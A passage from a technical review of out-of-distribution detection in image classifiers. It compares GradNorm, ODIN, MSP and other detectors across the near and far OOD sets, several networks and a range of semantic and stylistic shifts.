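### SSB-hard and NINCO separately

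The near and far averages combine sets on which GradNorm performs very differently. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors with OpenOOD's code and the same pretrained ResNet-50, and reported each set separately. Their averages for MSP and GradNorm are within 0.01 points of the earlier ones. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Set | MSP | GradNorm | ViM | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
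| SSB-hard (near) | 72.09 | 71.90 | 65.47 | 72.89 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.95 | 74.02 | 78.61 | 83.45 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.41 | 93.89 | 89.44 | 97.06 |
| Textures (far) | 82.43 | 92.05 | 97.95 | 96.90 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.86 | 84.83 | 90.45 | 93.26 |

GradNorm practically ties with MSP on SSB-hard, the harder of the two near sets, but is 5.9 points behind on NINCO, which accounts for almost all of its near-OOD deficit. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked NINCO's images by hand, so mislabelled familiar objects are unlikely to explain GradNorm's deficit there. ViM has nearly the same near-OOD average as GradNorm, but most of its deficit comes from SSB-hard, where it is 6.6 points behind MSP, compared with 1.3 on NINCO.

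The far average is just as uneven. GradNorm's lead comes entirely from plants and textures. On OpenImage-O's general photographs, it only ties with MSP on AUROC, but it rejects more familiar images. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images in OpenImage-O, GradNorm rejects 68% of the familiar ones (its FPR95), compared with 50% for MSP. For NINCO, the figures are 79% and 57%.

ODIN shows a similar pattern on ImageNet-200. *RankOOD* (2025) lists its FPR95 on each set:

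| Set | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 66.00 | 73.51 |
| NINCO | 43.65 | 60.00 |
| iNaturalist | 26.48 | 22.39 |
| Textures | 44.58 | 42.99 |
| OpenImage-O | 35.23 | 37.30 |

Lower is better here, so ODIN improves on MSP for plants. It also does better on textures, but the difference is within the spread between training runs. ODIN does slightly worse than MSP on general photographs and much worse on NINCO, and the gap on SSB-hard is about half the gap on NINCO.

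Both methods beat MSP on plants and textures, neither beats it on general photographs, and both do worst relative to MSP on NINCO. Describing either method as good on far tests and poor on near ones is therefore too coarse. The result for general photographs also depends on the network. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K, GradNorm beats MSP by 4.2 points on OpenImage-O, but still trails it by 4.1 points on NINCO.

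### CIFAR and the number of classes

The near–far pattern mostly disappears on the small-image benchmarks. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' AUROC results in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | far | CIFAR-100 near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 79.90 | 79.28 |
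| GradNorm | 54.90 | 57.55 | 70.13 | 69.14 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 74.98 | 81.70 |
| MDS | 84.20 | 89.72 | 58.69 | 69.39 |
| MDSEns | 60.43 | 73.90 | 46.31 | 66.00 |

GradNorm is close to chance on both groups for CIFAR-10, even though the far group includes handwritten digits and house numbers. Its near and far scores differ by 2.7 points, which is less than the spread of its far score across training runs (3.2 points). ODIN scores 5.1 points lower on the near group than on the far group for CIFAR-10, but it trails MSP on both.

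On CIFAR-100, both methods score slightly higher on the near sets than on the far ones, as do MSP and the energy score. ViM and the two Mahalanobis entries, which use the geometry of the features, still do worse on the near sets. ODIN shows a weaker version of its ImageNet pattern, scoring 1.5 points above MSP on the far sets and 0.4 points below it on the near ones.

G-ODIN is the exception among the perturbation detectors. On CIFAR-10 it beats MSP on both groups, scoring 89.12% near and 95.51% far, and on CIFAR-100 its far score of 85.67% is nearly 8 points above MSP's. On ImageNet-1K that advantage almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that methods that change training often beat post-hoc detectors on CIFAR, but usually not on ImageNet.

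GradNorm moves in the opposite direction. It can be compared with MSP on the same type of network throughout, because Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for every benchmark except ImageNet-1K, and Shin and Kim tested one there. The last two columns show GradNorm's AUROC minus MSP's, in points.

| Training classes | Number | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −33.1 | −33.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −10.1 | −8.6 |
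| ImageNet-200 | 200 | −10.6 | −5.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | −2.6 | +8.0 |

GradNorm's far-OOD deficit shrinks with each increase in the number of classes and becomes a lead only at 1,000. Its near-OOD deficit also shrinks overall but never disappears. The number of classes may not be the cause, because the CIFAR benchmarks also have smaller images and different OOD sets. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K make a cleaner comparison because they share the same OOD sets, but their classifiers came from different training runs. The result that made GradNorm well known comes from the largest of the four scales and doesn't hold at the other three.

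### The same detector on other networks

Changing the network affects GradNorm even more than changing the data set. Shin and Kim tested seven networks trained on ImageNet-1K with publicly available weights. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional design, and MaxViT-T combines convolutions with a transformer. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Network | MSP near | MSP far | GradNorm near | GradNorm far |
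|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.43 | 83.00 | 69.87 | 90.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.02 | 85.23 | 72.96 | 90.26 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 78.06 | 86.61 | 64.23 | 69.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.53 | 86.04 | 39.28 | 41.74 |
| Swin-T | 76.75 | 86.30 | 47.59 | 35.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.28 | 82.33 | 40.55 | 15.58 |
| MaxViT-T | 75.92 | 86.71 | 42.11 | 37.94 |

Only the two ordinary ResNets show the familiar pattern, in which GradNorm leads on far-OOD sets and trails on near-OOD sets. A Wide-ResNet50-2 is a ResNet-50 with wider internal layers, yet GradNorm scores 21 points lower with it on the far sets. On the last four networks, GradNorm is below chance on both groups, so it usually ranks an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one. On three of them, it does even worse on the far sets than on the near ones. The most extreme case is ConvNeXt-B, where reversing the score would give a far AUROC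 of 84.42%, slightly better than MSP's. But the same reversal on a ResNet-50 would give about 10%, so a user would have to know in advance whether to reverse the score for a given network.

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, found the same instability on six other classifiers. SUN and Places are two of the sets on which GradNorm did well in 2021, with AUROCs of 89.03% and 84.82%. Across the six classifiers, its average AUROC on those two sets was 53.13%, barely above chance, while MSP's was 83.08%. Both sets consist of scenes, so the drop isn't caused by similarity to the training classes.

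Liu and colleagues also separately tested the two factors that GradNorm multiplies, the feature norm and the softmax output's distance from uniform. On a Swin transformer with iNaturalist as the OOD set, the distance from uniform had an AUROC of 94.64%. The feature norm had an AUROC of 4.05%, which means that the OOD image had the larger norm in about 96% of pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image. The product of the two factors had an AUROC of only 33.79% because the feature norm ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

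The feature norm was more useful on BiT, the ResNetv2-101 design from the 2021 experiments. It reached about 74% on both iNaturalist and Textures, but only 53.97% on OpenImage-O. GradNorm scored 70.68% on OpenImage-O, 12 points below both MSP and the distance from uniform alone. With the weights that Huang and colleagues had released, GradNorm scored 73.59% and MSP scored 80.18%, so even on the original network, GradNorm's advantage did not extend to a set of general photographs.

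GradNorm can work on one transformer and fail on another with the same basic design. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it averaged 93.63% AUROC on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O with a ViT-B/16 that took larger input images. In Shin and Kim's tests, it averaged 41.74% on the same three sets with a ViT-B/16 that had different weights.

ODIN is much steadier than GradNorm across classifiers. Over the same six classifiers and four OOD sets, its average AUROC was 81.98%, compared with 81.55% for MSP and 55.75% for GradNorm. On individual classifiers, ODIN ranged from 2.7 points worse than MSP to 5.2 points better. Liu and colleagues took ODIN's figures from an earlier paper rather than rerunning it, but a drop as large as GradNorm's would still be visible. None of the four sets is SSB-hard or NINCO, so these results show stability across networks but don't measure near-OOD performance.

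The performance of several detectors that don't use gradients also depends on the network. In Shin and Kim's results, ASH is the best standalone detector on both groups with a ResNet-50 but falls below chance on both with a Swin-T. The Mahalanobis detector improves on the near sets from 55.44% with a ResNet-50 to 79.03% with a ViT-B/16, where it beats MSP by 5.5 points. A ranking of detectors on a single ResNet-50 therefore partly reflects how well each one suits that network.

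*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors, including ODIN and GradNorm, on 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, with detector settings retuned for each network. The kind of OOD set accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The choice of detector accounted for only 7% by itself, and the pairing of detector and network for another 21%. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better for detection. One modern training recipe raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC across detectors from 89.1% to 74.3%.

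### The best near-OOD scores in 2025 and 2026

Near-OOD detection on an ordinary ResNet-50 has improved slowly. ASH's 78.17% was the best post-hoc result in OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 82.16% by using a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image. Three years later, Shin and Kim reached 81.34% without retraining the classifier. Their method, PLUS, finds the 16 feature directions most active for each class, measures how unusual an image is along the directions of its predicted class, and adds this measurement to an existing detector's score. The best combination on each of the seven networks they tested scored between 75.20% and 84.95%.

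PLUS raised the near-OOD average of every detector, including GradNorm, on every network. On a ResNet-50, GradNorm with PLUS scored 78.54% on SSB-hard, the highest of all 36 detectors and combinations in the comparison. On NINCO, the other near-OOD set, it scored 79.27%, below plain MSP, the simplest baseline.

*GAFD-CC* (2025) reports similar results for a detector that compares an image's features with the classifier's weights for all classes. Averaged over several networks, it scored 74.98% on SSB-hard and 85.52% on NINCO, for a mean of 80.25%. ODIN's 74.75% and GradNorm's 72.96% on a ResNet-50 are about 5 to 7 points lower, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

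Much larger gains have come from replacing the network. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a transformer with extensive pretraining. The highest AUROC was 92.7% on SSB-hard and 96.7% on NINCO. However, EVA02-L was fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes, before ImageNet-1K, so it had probably learned to recognise many of the supposedly unfamiliar classes in SSB-hard. The 21 detectors did not include ODIN or GradNorm, so their scores on this network are unknown, and GradNorm's record on other transformers makes them hard to guess.

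Using EVA02-L also changes which sets count as near under OpenOOD v1.5's rule of sorting by difficulty. The network's best score on Textures was 94.1%, lower than on NINCO, so the rule would rank NINCO as easier than Textures.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder near-distribution test from 655 ImageNet validation images that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected the same way as the familiar ones, and each was similar enough to a training class to get past the original labellers. On this set, EVA02-L's best AUROC fell to 84.2%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the model's best detector also accepted 65% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 17% on NINCO. The lowest error in the study, about 51%, came from a vision-language model,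 which matches images to text, after the researchers gave it a generated list of classes closely related to ImageNet's.

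## Does semantic similarity explain the failures?

A common explanation for poor near-OOD detection is that unfamiliar objects share parts with familiar ones. A fur seal has much the same flippers, whiskers and body shape as a sea lion. A classifier that recognises sea lions by those parts will produce similar features for a fur seal and confidently predict *sea lion*.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*. They trained a classifier that splits an image's features into several parts and predicts a class for each part, then checked whether that combination of classes had occurred in the training images. The combination was new for 67.9% of iNaturalist's plants. SSB-hard images produced known combinations more often than the plants did, which suggests that parts of the SSB-hard images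 resemble parts of the training classes. Dai and colleagues didn't test ODIN or GradNorm, though, and for those detectors the explanation also requires that similar features lead to similar gradients.

### From similar features to similar gradients

GradNorm's score depends only on the last layer's features and weights, so two images with nearly identical features get nearly identical scores, however much their pixels differ. But the same is true of MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score.

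ODIN is different because it uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. At a high temperature, the chain rule gives

∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T) ≈ (1/T) · J(x)ᵀ (w_ŷ − w̄),

where w_ŷ is the list of last-layer weights for the predicted class, w̄ is the average of these lists over all classes, and J(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel value. If the classifier predicts *sea lion* for both a sea lion and a fur seal, w_ŷ − w̄ is the same for both. J(x) can still differ, because two images can produce the same features and respond differently to small pixel changes.

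ODIN could therefore separate some images that MSP and GradNorm cannot. Similarity would make ODIN fail only if the shared parts also made the features about equally sensitive to the pixels. Liang and colleagues compared gradient norms between whole data sets, not between closely matched classes, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Difficulty measured by confidence

If similarity is the cause, detection should get worse as the unfamiliar classes get closer to the training classes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, built a graded test from ImageNet-21K. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, any broader or narrower versions of them, and objects that usually appear alongside them, such as pool tables with pool balls. They then gave each remaining class u a severity score:

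s(u) = (1/150) Σ κ(x), summed over 150 images of the class,

where κ(x) is the detector's confidence score for image x. With MSP as the detector, a class is severe if the network assigns its images a high top probability. Galil and colleagues sorted the classes by severity and picked eleven groups of 1,000 at evenly spaced percentiles, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest). They tested each group on 50 other images per class.

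They ran this procedure on 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers. With MSP, every network's AUROC fell as severity rose, to near chance at level 10. ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, performed best at every level.

ODIN outperformed MSP on most of the networks but did worse on others, and the difference also depended on the difficulty level. On ViT-L/32-384, ODIN's AUROC gain over MSP grew with difficulty, from 0.4% at level 0 to 9% at level 10. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, by contrast, ODIN beats MSP only on the far sets.

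The pixel gradient probably explains little of the improvement. Galil and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and an ε of 0.00001, both chosen by a search on seven networks. That ε is 140 times smaller than the 0.0014 recommended for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet. MaxLogit, which uses no gradient, improved the same transformer by 10.6% and gave the best result of any pairing of network and detector in the study. An entropy detector, which measures how widely the softmax spreads its probability, also uses no gradient and beat MSP in most cases.

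Comparisons between detectors also need care because Galil and colleagues rebuilt the levels for each detector. ODIN's level 10 contains the classes that are hardest for ODIN, which may differ from those in MSP's level 10. The detectors can still be compared at level 10 if each one scores lowest on its own level 10 classes. On ViT-L/32-384, ODIN would then beat MSP by at least 9% on MSP's hardest classes too. This argument doesn't work for the middle levels.

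A bigger problem for the similarity hypothesis is that severity measures the network's confidence, not semantic similarity. A class can reach level 10 because it resembles a training class or because the network is overconfident about it for an unrelated reason. Sorting classes by confidence also nearly guarantees that a confidence-based detector will do worse at each successive level, whatever the cause.

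Most of the unfamiliar classes appear at every level, from 0 to 10, for at least one of the 525 networks. A class's meaning is the same for all the networks, so meaning alone can't determine how hard the class is to detect.

Some classes are hard for nearly every network. The clearest example is the viceroy butterfly, which differs from the monarch, an ImageNet class, by a black line across its hindwing. All the networks labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Extreme resemblance seems to make a class hard for every network, but for most other classes the difficulty depends on the network.

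Some of the apparent failures at the hardest levels may be correct responses to images that contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from this test set and found an object from a training class in 38.2% of them. For example, one of the supposedly unfamiliar classes is *orange tree*, but orange is a training class. Sorting by confidence would tend to push such images into the hardest levels, where recognising the familiar object counts as an error.

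### Difficulty measured by meaning

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, graded images using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, instead of the confidence of the classifier under test. They split CLIP's features into two halves, the first capturing what an image shows and the second how it looks. The split worked fairly well. The first half alone classified 67.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the full features and 7.3% for the second half alone. Using only the first half, they then measured how far each ImageNet-21K image is from the nearest ImageNet-1K images and divided the ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of semantic distance.

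The table shows how much AUROC rises per level on a ResNet-50, according to a straight line fitted to the results. The last column multiplies that slope by the seven steps from the closest level to the most distant.

| Detector | Points per level | Rise over seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.64 | 46 |
| MSP | 5.59 | 39 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 39 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 37 |
| MDS | 3.50 | 25 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 9 |

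Semantic similarity strongly affects most detectors. As similarity increases, ODIN's performance falls at close to the same rate as MSP's, so similarity explains much of ODIN's decline on near images but very little of the difference between the two detectors.

Semantic distance does not explain why GradNorm trails MSP on OpenOOD's near ImageNet-1K sets but leads it on the far ones. If it did, GradNorm should gain on MSP as the images become more distant in meaning. But GradNorm hardly responds to semantic distance, and it loses about 4.3 points to MSP with each further level of distance. Its lead on plants and textures must come from something else about those images.

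Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm relies on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. The number of objects in an image may also matter. GradNorm did much worse overall on their second test set, which consists of generated images, although its slope rose to 2.85 points per level, compared with 2.33 for MSP. Long and colleagues note that each generated image tends to show one object, while many photographs in ImageNet-21K show several. A single object gives a less uniform softmax output, which GradNorm scores as more familiar. If they are right, some of GradNorm's success on ordinary photographs comes from flagging images with several objects, whether or not the objects are new.

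This scale is least reliable at its closest levels. Long and colleagues kept images that arguably show a training class, such as animals labelled by subspecies, so part of the rise in AUROC may come from images that a detector is right to accept. They also treat CLIP's output as reliable, but CLIP itself has trouble with fine distinctions. In tests by Galil and colleagues, the best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other networks on average across the levels but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the names, because "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" are similar as text.

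Biological classification gives a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on any network. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) trained one set of classifiers on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, all from scratch so that no network had already been trained on the test species. They graded other species by the number of steps up the tree of life to the nearest ancestor shared with a training species. New species one step away, in the same genus as a training species, were the hardest to detect. MaxLogit's AUROC on them was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, and it generally rose with distance.

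Plants and fungi were an exception. They are the most distant from birds and insects, yet they were harder to detect than the animals one step closer. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, so the networks have learned features that respond to them. This fits an explanation based on shared features better than one based on semantic similarity.

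They also tested the role of shared features by changing how the network was trained. One method discouraged the network from learning features common to related species, which moved new species away from their closest relatives in feature space. AUROC on the hardest group rose to 69.9% for birds and 76.6% for insects, as expected if similarity explains the failures. But AUROC also rose, to 69.3% and 76.6%, with a method that encouraged common features and moved new species closer to their relatives. Detection therefore depends on more than distance from the nearest familiar class, even among closely related species. The main comparison covered MaxLogit, nearest-neighbour distance and disagreement between several networks, but no gradient detector.

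### Fur seals, donuts and spiders

NINCO's results for individual classes show how badly similarity can affect an otherwise good detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues got their lowest average error from a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The table lists some of the classes on which this detector did worst.

| Unfamiliar class | ImageNet class it is confused with | Wrongly accepted |
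|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% |

These figures show that a strong detector can fail almost completely on close lookalikes, but they are not evidence about how gradient detectors handle the same classes, because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested neither ODIN nor GradNorm. The classes that networks confuse are also not exactly the same as those that people confuse. Most people would struggle to tell the spiders apart, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel.

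A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which includes *fur seal* as a class, labelled 92% of the same fur seal photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. The photographs therefore contain enough information for a network of this kind to tell the two animals apart.

However, that network had learned from labelled fur seals, which a detector doesn't have. It also doesn't follow that the ImageNet-1K classifier's features still contain the distinction. The transformer that accepted 98% of the fur seals had itself been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so it had probably learned to recognise them. Either its later training on 1,000 classes removed the distinction or the detector failed to use it.

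Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, developed a way to separate these two possibilities. He trained a ResNet-34 on six CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as unfamiliar. To see how much information the network's features held, he trained a second model on them, with labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes. He then repeated this with features from a network trained on all ten classes. He did the same for CIFAR-100, with 80 familiar classes and 20 unfamiliar ones. The table gives AUROC in percent.

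| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.4 | 67.5 |
| MaxLogit | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| Model trained with labelled unfamiliar images, same features | 90.5 | 78.9 |
| Same, with features learned from all classes | 98.7 | 80.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the features contained far more information about the unfamiliar classes than MaxLogit used. A better score could close a gap of 12.9 points with the same features, and better features would add another 8.2. On CIFAR-100, a better score could gain at most about 7 points with the same features, and even a network trained on every class reached only 80.9%.

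In another experiment, Garrepalli trained the CIFAR-10 network to both reconstruct and classify images, which forced it to keep more detail. The model trained with labels reached 98.3% on the network's features, but MaxLogit reached only 78.7%, about one point more than before. The features held nearly all the information needed for detection, and MaxLogit didn't use most of it. Similar scores therefore don't prove that two images have similar features. These experiments don't include a gradient detector either, but GradNorm uses the same layer as MaxLogit.

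### Missing familiar features and unused new ones

The familiarity hypothesis, which Lang and colleagues credit to Dietterich and Guyer, could explain why scores ignore so much information. It holds that classifiers detect unfamiliar objects by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The logit for *sea lion* is a weighted sum of features. A picture of a truck has few of the features with large positive weights, so the logit is low and the detector rejects the picture. A fur seal has most of those features, and what distinguishes it from a sea lion has little effect on the sum.

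If the hypothesis is right, detectors should make two other kinds of error. They would reject a sea lion half hidden behind a rock, because some of the expected features are missing. They would also accept a picture of an unfamiliar animal next to a sea lion, because all the expected features are there. ODIN would share these weaknesses, since it perturbs the image to increase the evidence for the predicted class without testing for evidence against it.

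Critics accept that existing detectors work this way but argue that detection doesn't have to. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss objects whose new features make them unusual. It proposes measuring what the familiar features leave unexplained and adding that to the score.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz et al., 2025) attributes the failures to the last layer's weights. For each class, that layer gives many features small weights, because features that matter for other classes would interfere with this class's logit. An unfamiliar object may activate these features in unusual ways, but the small weights suppress the evidence before it reaches the logit. The detector therefore compares both the raw and the weighted features with their averages for the predicted class.

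They illustrate the idea by comparing images from one ImageNet class with the NINCO images that a large transformer most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.96 for the ImageNet images and 8.14 for the NINCO images, a difference of 9%. Their own score averaged 0.647 and 0.369, a difference of 43%. The raw features differ much more than the logits do in this example, but it covers only one class, and averages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

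This argument also suggests how GradNorm could fall below MSP on lookalikes. Suppose a classifier has three features (flippers, whiskers and thick fur) and three classes (sea lion, otter and truck). The sea lion logit is twice the sum of the flipper and whisker values, the otter logit equals the fur value, and the truck logit is 0 for both images.

| Image | Features | Logits | MSP | Feature norm | GradNorm |
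|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 2, 2, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 0.999 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Fur seal | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | 6 | 8.0 |

In this invented example, MSP narrowly ranks the two images correctly. GradNorm ranks them wrongly by a wide margin, because the fur raises the feature norm by half and barely changes the softmax output. The fur is evidence that the animal is unfamiliar, but it raises the GradNorm score, which is meant to be higher for familiar inputs.

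How often this happens depends on whether unfamiliar images have larger or smaller feature norms than familiar ones. PostMax, an earlier detector, divides the top logit by a feature norm, on the assumption that unfamiliar images have larger norms. GradNorm multiplies by a feature norm, so it benefits if unfamiliar images have smaller norms. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that published results show no consistent pattern. This fits GradNorm's erratic record across networks, including the Swin transformer, on which iNaturalist's plants nearly always had larger norms than familiar images.

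Similarity alone would not explain why GradNorm does worse than MSP, since it makes detection harder for both. The gap requires something specific to GradNorm's score, such as a feature norm that is larger for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones. Similarity also cannot explain why GradNorm stays close to chance on CIFAR-10's far sets, which contain no lookalikes.

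## Do the detectors respond to image style more than to new classes?

Differences in image style and source could explain why GradNorm beats MSP on plants and textures, which semantic similarity doesn't explain. Images in the far sets differ from ImageNet's in these ways as well as in class, so a detector can reject them without responding to the new class. Near sets look more like ImageNet, which removes this shortcut.

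If gradient detectors respond to image style more than to new classes, they should lose their advantage over MSP when the new classes come from the same source as the training images. They should also be more likely than MSP to reject familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, such as a cartoon of a dog.

### New classes from the same source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set with different classes from ImageNet-1K but as few other differences as possible. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's. They removed the training classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. They also removed all living things, because WordNet categorizes them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't place *cattle* under *herbivore*, although photographs of herbivores often show cattle.

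That left 5,074 classes. The three researchers considered only those that share a direct parent with a training class, as *food processor* does with *microwave*. They then spent 20 hours discarding classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table compares the detectors' average AUROC on this set with their average on OpenImage-O, whose general photographs come from a different source. MaxCosine scores an image by the largest cosine similarity between its features and a class's weights. ASH-B is a variant of ASH.

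| Detector | OpenImage-O | Gain over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | – | 79.8 | – |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | +3.3 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6 | +3.0 | 79.9 | +0.1 |
| MaxCosine | 85.8 | +1.2 | 80.7 | +0.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | +4.3 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | +5.5 | 79.5 | −0.3 |

The detectors that beat MSP by the most on OpenImage-O do not beat it on ImageNet-OOD. The other three (KNN, the Mahalanobis detector and ReAct, which clips unusually large features) perform worse than MSP on both datasets, by a much wider margin on ImageNet-OOD.

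Even MaxLogit's remaining gain came from accepting more of the familiar images that the network had misclassified, not from recognising new classes better. When Yang and colleagues compared new-class images only with familiar images that the network had classified correctly, MaxLogit did slightly worse than MSP (86.3% against 86.9%). It did better only when the comparison used misclassified familiar images (61.8% against 54.7%).

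None of the nine detectors uses a gradient, but a separate experiment on one ResNet-50 included ODIN and GradNorm. It tested ODIN with and without its input perturbation, at a temperature of 1,000 and an ε of 0.0014.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Gain over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.0 | – | 79.2 | – |
| ODIN, temperature only | 87.4 | +3.4 | 80.4 | +1.2 |
| ODIN with perturbation | 86.5 | +2.5 | 80.1 | +0.9 |
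| GradNorm | 80.4 | −3.6 | 73.8 | −5.4 |

ODIN's results fit the prediction, since its gain shrinks by more than half. But the gain comes from the temperature, and the perturbation slightly reduces AUROC on both sets. The pixel gradient therefore doesn't help ODIN detect OpenImage-O images, at least with these settings.

GradNorm fits the prediction less well because it is already behind on OpenImage-O. Its deficit grows by 1.8 points, which is in the predicted direction but much smaller than ASH-B's loss of 5.8 points.

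ODIN also beats MSP on ImageNet-OOD, although it trails MSP on OpenOOD's near sets. So new classes from the same source aren't enough to push ODIN below MSP. ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, which may matter because this excludes lookalikes such as fur seals and spiders.

A later detector provides more evidence on ODIN's temperature scaling. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) score an image by the average gap between its top logit and the others, which also determines ODIN's ranking at a high temperature without the perturbation. Their main version uses only the top 20% of the logits. With CLIP as the classifier, their detector beat the softmax score by 1.6 points on ImageNet-OOD and 2.8 points on NINCO, so the average gap can help on near sets, at least in this form and with CLIP.

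OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in how close their classes are to the training classes, as well as in image source. Every class in ImageNet-OOD shares a WordNet parent with a training class, while the images in OpenImage-O weren't selected for such closeness. The gains could therefore shrink on ImageNet-OOD because its classes are closer in meaning to the training classes, because its images come from the same source as the training images, or both. Yang and colleagues have some direct evidence that the detectors respond to style. The images that ViM rejects and MSP accepts tend to look like textures, and those that ASH-B rejects and MSP accepts tend to contain text. Images with an unusual look were more common in OpenImage-O, but this evidence comes from inspecting a small number of examples.

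### Equal distances, different changes

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues controls for how far the images are from the training data. They compared ImageNet-OOD, which has new classes in a familiar style, with ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in new styles, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys.

They measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network that had learned without labels from a different collection. They then divided each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances and calculated how well each detector separated each group from ImageNet-1K. Finally, they fitted a straight line for each set:

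AUROC = α + β · distance

A higher α on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-OOD means that a detector flags restyled objects more easily than objects from new classes, after allowing for distance. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct but overlapped for MSP. The newer detectors therefore respond more strongly to a change of style than to an equally large change of class. The size of a change is measured with a separate network's features, though, and another network might match the images differently.

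For example, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked one photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. MSP still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but energy ranked it above only 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

This sensitivity makes detectors reject familiar images that the classifier labels correctly. The table shows the percentage of these images that each detector rejects when a user sets its threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions.

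| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| MaxLogit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

MSP is far from immune to changes of style, but the other detectors discard many more images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so a detector should score 50%, which is chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, which is evidence that its low-level statistics match ImageNet's. But they tended to flag blurred images as unfamiliar and to rate noisy images as more familiar than ordinary ones. Some of the response to image quality therefore comes from the network's structure and the score's formula.

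The detectors' sensitivity to the drawings and cartoons in ImageNet-R must come at least partly from what the network learned. With untrained networks, the detectors tended to rate these images as more familiar than ordinary photographs, whereas with trained networks they rated them as less familiar.

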